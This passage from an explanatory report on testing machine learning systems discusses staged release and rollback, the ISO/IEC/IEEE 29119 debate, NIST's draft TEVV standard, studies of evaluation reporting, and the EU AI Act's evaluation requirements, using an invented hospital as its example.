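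After release, the hospital has to distinguish a real decline from chance. If it checks 100 X-rays a week and accuracy falls from 94% to 90%, the drop is only 1.7 times the standard error, so one bad week is weak evidence of a real decline. Over four weeks, the same drop is 3.4 times the standard error, but by then the model has been worse for a month. A more sensitive alarm would detect the decline sooner but cause more false alarms. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, the hospital should expect two or three a year.

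An alarm is useful only if the hospital can act on it. Rollback means returning to the previous version, which requires keeping that version in working order and deciding in advance who may switch back. For systems that act on the outside world or retain memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the four properties of Rabanser and colleagues. Returning to last month's booking agent doesn't restore the appointments that this month's agent cancelled. Before release, the hospital should practise undoing the agent's actions in the copy of the booking system with invented patients.

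### Failures that cannot happen once

Staged release finds failures by letting a few of them happen. This is reasonable when they are common enough to appear early, easy to notice and possible to repair. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that agents often have a few catastrophic failures among many harmless ones. An early stage with few users will probably produce only harmless ones.

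Some releases can't be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can't withdraw the model if it later turns out to help people build weapons. Even a developer that keeps the weights private can't take back instructions that someone has already received. Containment can also fail before any customer has access, as it did in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026.

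For failures like these, the developer has to rely mostly on work before release, even though the tests are imperfect. The developer can attack the system, test for the dangerous ability directly and limit what the system can do. The hospital might let its agent book routine check-ups after a short trial, because staff can correct a wrong date. It should not use a limited release to find out whether the agent ever cancels a course of chemotherapy. It can block that action in the booking software and require a member of staff to make any such cancellation.

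## How machine learning guidelines compare with software testing standards

A hospital can require in a contract that its booking agent be unable to cancel chemotherapy, because anyone can check whether the software blocks that. It is much harder to specify how well the supplier must test everything else the agent does. Software engineers have written testing standards for ordinary programs, chiefly the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, and an organisation can claim to conform to them. Some people want an equally firm standard for machine learning, so that buyers and regulators can hold organisations to it. Others fear that a standard would commit testers to particular methods before anyone knows which ones work.

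### Item by item

The right-hand column of this table draws mainly on four documents: ISO/IEC's TS 42119-2, which applies the 29119 series to AI; NIST's AI 800-2, on benchmarks; the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, on attacks; and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | 29119 series | Machine learning guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for tests | Requirements and risks | Risks (TS 42119-2), a construct (AI 800-2) or a threat model (Carlini and colleagues) |
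| Expected results | Written down for each test case | Labels that may be wrong, relations between outputs, or a grading model's verdicts |
| Test design | Named techniques, such as equivalence partitioning | The same techniques, samples of test items, and attacks designed for each defence |
| Coverage and exit criteria | The test plan sets both | No agreed measure of coverage; margins of error or hours of attack can take its place |
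| Handling of defects | An incident report for each unexpected result | Advice on finding patterns in failures; draft severity scales for jailbreaks |
| Regression after change | Retest the repair and rerun old tests | Also repeat model tests during use, and attack the repaired system afresh |
| Documentation | Templates for plans, test cases and reports | Lists of what to report, such as prompts, settings and versions |
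| Independence | The organisation decides how independent its testers should be | The EU code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Attackers | Security testing is one test type among many | The attacker knows the defence and adapts to it |
| Statistical claims | Usually a pass or fail for each test case | An estimate with a margin of error |
| Conformance | Full or tailored, for Parts 2 to 4 | Possible for TS 42119-2; AI 800-2 and the 2019 guidelines are only advice |

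Part 2 of the 29119 series of software testing standards has testers record traceability, the links from each requirement to the tests that check it, but most machine learning guidelines do not. Suppose the hospital has 12 requirements for the model that drafts sentences about X-rays. (The hospital numbers in this section are invented.) Its 500-image benchmark scores the finding, the lung and the urgency, so it covers three of the requirements. Unlike a score of 90%, a traceability record would show that nothing tests the other nine, such as the requirement to flag images too poor to read. It would also show which expected results to rewrite if the hospital changed its urgency scale.

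Each requirement for a model should have a set of test images, a measure and a threshold, because a single input with one expected result proves little. In the MLTE process, developers similarly choose a measurement and an acceptable range for each property. Guidance on benchmarks usually starts from a single construct, so an evaluator can follow all of it without noticing that the user's other needs are untested.

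Software testers also have a stricter procedure for handling failures. They report each unexpected result as an incident, which someone investigates, and they retest to confirm the repair. A model that gets 50 of 500 X-rays wrong would produce 50 incidents, and developers can't repair most of them one at a time. The hospital could instead open one incident for each pattern of errors, such as low accuracy on patients lying down, and close it once accuracy on new images of these patients exceeds an agreed threshold.

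In other respects the software standards fall short. Fixing an ordinary program until it passes its tests usually makes it better. But a supplier that keeps rewriting its drafting model's prompt until the model does well on the same 500 X-rays is training on the test, and the score could badly mislead the hospital. The supplier could do this while following the processes in Part 2 and keeping perfect records.

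Machine learning guidelines call for separating tuning data from evaluation data, reporting margins of error, and testing against attackers who know the defence. A team can include all of these in the test documents defined by the software testing standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. For example, the completion criteria in a test plan could include "margin of error below two points" or "200 hours of attack by people who did not build the system".

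TS 42119-2 makes Parts 2 and 3 of the 29119 series compulsory, but not Part 4, which covers techniques for designing tests. A supplier that conforms has planned, run and recorded its tests in a prescribed way, but the hospital still has to read the records to find out whether the tests were any good. A certificate would show even less about how well a system resists attacks, since Carlini and colleagues warned that an ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their checklist.

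### The dispute over 29119

Software testers have disagreed about whether the 29119 series is worth following. ISO (2013) described its purpose as giving any organisation an internationally agreed set of standards for any form of software testing. In 2014 the International Society for Software Testing started a petition to stop the series. InfoQ (2014) reported that testers' reactions were largely negative, and that James Christie had spoken against the standard at CAST, a testing conference.

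The critics' deepest objection was that good testing depends on the project. Cem Kaner, who supports "context-driven" testing, argued in *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119* that imposing a standard on testers who would not otherwise agree to it was a political power play. Kaner expected that if people accepted 29119 as a description of good practice, they would treat context-driven testing as bad practice. Kaner doubted the petition would achieve much but preferred to protest anyway.

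Other critics worried about paperwork and money. One, writing on the testing website DevelopSense, argued that the series would produce documents that had little to do with testing. This critic also wanted the opposition on record in case a lawyer or auditor later asked a tester why they had not followed an internationally agreed standard. A signatory who ran a company argued in TechWell's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love ISO 29119* (2014) that an industry of compliance and training grows up around an expensive, complex standard.

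Supporters replied mainly that the petition was the wrong way to object. Andrew Banks, who sat on the British panel that followed the standard's development, advised critics in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections* to work through their national standards bodies. The trade magazine Professional Tester also opposed the petition, in *Book burners threaten (old) new testing standard* (2014), but feared that too many committees had already spoiled the standard. According to an encyclopedia article on Akarinohon, Stuart Reid, who led the working group, answered some of the objections that September, but it is unclear whether the group did anything further.

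Banks' advice is reasonable for someone who wants to change a clause, but it doesn't address Kaner's objection to having a common standard at all. The petition did not stop the series. ISO has since withdrawn the 2013 editions, but only because newer ones replaced them. TS 42119-2 now extends the documentation requirements to AI.

The best way to find out whether the standard improves testing would be to compare the faults that users find in similar projects with and without it. Machine learning research provides some indirect evidence about written guidance. In the CheckList experiment, testers who received a list of capabilities found more bugs than those who worked unaided, so some structure seems to help. But some researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines on attacks still tested their defences badly, which is why Croce and Hein built AutoAttack. At least for attacks on image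 classifiers, a program that runs the test may help testers more than written instructions.

### NIST's outline for a standard

Kaner's objection is stronger for AI, because testers have had less time to find out what works. NIST largely accepts the objection in its 2025 outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The outline contains no tests that a system must pass and does not prescribe how to run tests. NIST explains that AI and the methods for testing it are changing too fast for a standard to be specific or technical.

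NIST instead proposes a framework for choosing methods. An organisation would set its objectives, turn them into requirements, and select evaluations that fit its budget, its skills and the system's stage of development. One appendix would give worked examples, and another would list common methods with their strengths and weaknesses. A mistake early in this process can invalidate every later step. If the hospital defines the security of its booking agent as the model's resistance to forged letters, the agent could pass every test even though the server holding patients' records has no password.

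Much of the outline is about the limits of testing:

- Testers often can't specify all the factors that affect a result, or hold them constant.
- Some requirements resist being turned into testable criteria, and testing may never settle heavily debated ones, such as whether a system behaves ethically.
- Results go out of date as the system or its surroundings change.
- The number of situations worth testing grows much faster than any budget.
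- Many findings are probabilities, which readers can easily mistake for certainties.

NIST also describes a trade-off between rich and precise measures. The hospital could measure radiologists' satisfaction with the drafts by counting how many words they change. Anyone could repeat that measurement, but a radiologist may leave a clumsy sentence alone for lack of time. A survey would reveal more about what radiologists think, but its results would be less precise and harder to reproduce.

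Because of these limits, NIST wants reports on AI evaluations to explain more than reports in other fields do. They should cover what the evaluators could not measure, how uncertain the results are, how they might change over time, and why the evaluators chose one objective over another. An outsider can check for these explanations even if the methods are new, so this part of the outline could become a firm requirement sooner than the rest.

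The standard itself is still some way off. NIST calls its planned text a "zero draft", meaning a thorough proposal that it will hand to an existing standards committee. It took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025 and was still drafting the text in March 2026. ANSI (2026) reported on 31 July that the project had released its first zero draft, but that one is about documenting models and datasets. On the day before, NIST's project page still offered only the outline for testing. Once the text exists, a US committee, INCITS/AI, has to propose it to the ISO/IEC committee on AI, which can accept, change or reject it. NIST will then have no more influence than any other contributor. (The TEVV-Athlon framework that NIST released in August 2026 is separate guidance.)

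NIST has not been entirely consistent about whether testing methods are ready for standards. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of NIST slides from March 2026, lists testing methods and metrics among the topics that urgently need standards and are ready for them. It lists conformity assessment, which means deciding whether a product or organisation meets a standard, among those that need more scientific work. The outline suggests one way to reconcile these positions. It describes supervised learning, which includes the X-ray classifier, as a relatively mature area with well-established methods, so a standard could be detailed for classifiers and more general for agents.

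### The case for more detail

AI developers asked for a similar division. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) uses a pneumonia classifier as its example of a system whose testing requirements are fairly easy to specify, because it takes one kind of input, gives one kind of answer, and people understand what can go wrong. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might be able to do. The Forum asked NIST for a separate appendix on these models, covering threat modelling and the use of experts in fields such as virology.

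The Forum also asked for guidance on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Suppose novices complete 20% of the steps in a dangerous task with a search engine and 25% with a model. The model adds only five percentage points, so the 25% figure alone would overstate its effect. The Forum represents the companies that would have to follow the guidance, and it recommended its own reports as a basis. That is a reason to have outsiders check the details, though it doesn't make the request for them wrong.

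The Forum also asked NIST to distinguish tests during development from conformity assessment. The methods overlap, but developers test to find and fix flaws, while buyers rely on an assessment to decide whether a product is acceptable. If every flaw found in development counted against the product, developers would have a reason to search less thoroughly.

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case, based on the law. The EU was the first jurisdiction to require evaluations of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models). But no standards existed to ensure that the evaluations were good, so a company could in principle comply by running a poor one.

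A buyer has the same problem. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two X-ray classifiers. One supplier tested its classifier on 100 images from its own archive, and the other used 5,000 images from four hospitals it had never worked with. Both can meet a general framework's requirement to explain why their method suited their objectives and budget. If the first reports 95% and the second 92%, the hospital might buy the worse product. A rule on the minimum number of images and where they come from would make the comparison much fairer.

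The argument against compulsory rules is that they may be wrong and hard to remove. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported NIST's approach partly because voluntary standards leave room for rapid technical change. Neuron coverage illustrates the risk. ISO/IEC's 2020 report on AI testing included it, but later studies found little connection between coverage and a model's flaws. If the report had made full neuron coverage compulsory, suppliers could have spent years working toward a target that did little to help them find flaws.

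Some details age more slowly. It would have been as sensible in 2019 as it is now to require suppliers to set thresholds before testing, keep tuning data out of the final test and report the number of test items. A rule naming the jailbreaks to try, however, would have been out of date within a year or two. A standard could make the lasting details compulsory and keep the others in an annex that a committee updates often.

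### What testers do and report

Testing practice is uneven even where testers have many methods available. Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, read the test code of 11 open-source machine learning projects, including systems for computer vision, language and recommendations. They found that the projects tested 17 properties, but only 20–30% of these often, including correctness, consistency and efficiency. Tests of bias and fairness made up 6% in recommendation systems and 3.9% in computer vision. Tests of security and privacy made up 2% in computer vision and 0.5% in language systems.

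One common strategy was oracle approximation, in which a test accepts any result close enough to the expected one. For example, a test might accept an accuracy of 0.9433 when the recorded value is 0.9431, because both round to 0.943. Some tolerance is sensible because training involves randomness and computers round decimal numbers, but somebody has to choose how much. If the tolerance is one percentage point and the team updates the recorded value after every release, accuracy could fall by almost a point each time without any test failing.

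The study covered a small sample of eleven projects and predates today's agents. It also counted only test code, so a company that hired people to attack its model, or measured fairness in a separate analysis, would appear to have done neither. Research papers have a similar gap, however. Hutchinson and colleagues sampled 200 papers and found that none included a fairness analysis and few broke results down by group.

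Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation Cards* that reporting is a larger problem. They collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked what information came with each score. To repeat an ordinary test of a language model, a reader needs at least the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, and the maximum length of its output. For agents, the reader also needs the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's work.

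| What the survey checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Results missing at least one basic setting | 96.5% |
| Results that omit the temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent results that omit the plan and limits | 100% |
| Documentation available for the median benchmark | 10.7% of the fields |
| Model and benchmark pairs with results from only one party | 98.2% |

For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the survey had results from both the developer and an independent evaluator. The developers reported none of the basic settings, while the independent evaluators reported an average of 16.6% of them. A list of required fields would be an easy way to improve reporting, since whoever ran the test must have chosen the settings or accepted the defaults.

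Unreported settings matter because different testers often get different scores. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations reported results on the same metric, the scores differed by more than the survey's threshold of 5%. Readers usually can't tell whether the cause was a different prompt, a different temperature or a mistake. Some gaps could also be due to chance, especially on short benchmarks, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

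The 10.7% figure probably makes benchmarks look worse than they are. Reuel and colleagues took much of the documentation from an existing collection of automatically written summaries. It covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark had no summary, though its designers may have published a good paper. A buyer comparing models would still have to find and read the paper for each benchmark.

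### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of this advice into legal duties. *Article 9*, the European Commission's official text of the Act's risk management rules, requires providers to test high-risk AI systems before selling them or putting them into service. They must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The tests must show that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Providers must also keep reviewing risks throughout the system's life, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

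Article 9 doesn't specify whether a threshold applies to the measured rate or the true rate, and it sets no confidence level or minimum number of cases. If a supplier required a true rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the classifier that flagged 92 of 100 pneumonia cases would fail, but one that flagged 920 of 1,000 would pass, because its margin of error is only 1.7 points. A supplier that applied the 90% threshold only to the measured rate might also argue that it had complied with Article 9.

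The EU planned to settle such details through harmonised standards. Regulators assume that a provider that follows one has met the corresponding legal requirements, which is called a presumption of conformity. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

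The amended dates depend on the kind of system. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, these systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. Rules for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. This later date would apply to a supplier whose X-ray classifier counts as a medical device.

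Only one harmonised standard has appeared so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management, meaning the policies and procedures a provider follows in its work. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October 2026. It can help a regulator judge whether a supplier has a sound testing process, but it doesn't specify how many X-rays are enough for a test. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development in October 2026.

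Different rules have applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers can comply by following a code of practice, though Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may choose another way. The code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and its chairs expected it to apply to about five to 15 companies.

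The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires full evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, three of the four qualities that Paskov and colleagues had proposed. Internal validity means that the result is correct for the test conditions, and reproducibility means that someone else could repeat the evaluation and get the same result.

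Other parts of the code are more specific:

- Evaluators must try to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could.
- They must test safeguards under attack, for example with jailbreaks.
- They need enough time, and the code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Qualified outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to a model already judged safe or the company searches early and finds nobody suitable.

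The code often calls for "state-of-the-art" techniques without naming them. This wording won't go out of date as a list of attacks would, but a company and a regulator may disagree about what counts as state of the art. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives more detail on the three qualities, with separate advice for benchmarks and for studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Companies don't have to follow RAND's suggestions.

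As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for harmonised standards on general-purpose models. The European Parliament notes that the Commission presents the code as a comparable tool, but that following it does not create a presumption of conformity. Signatories report on their evaluations to the EU's AI Office, so a company could give the office everything needed to repeat a test while publishing only the score.
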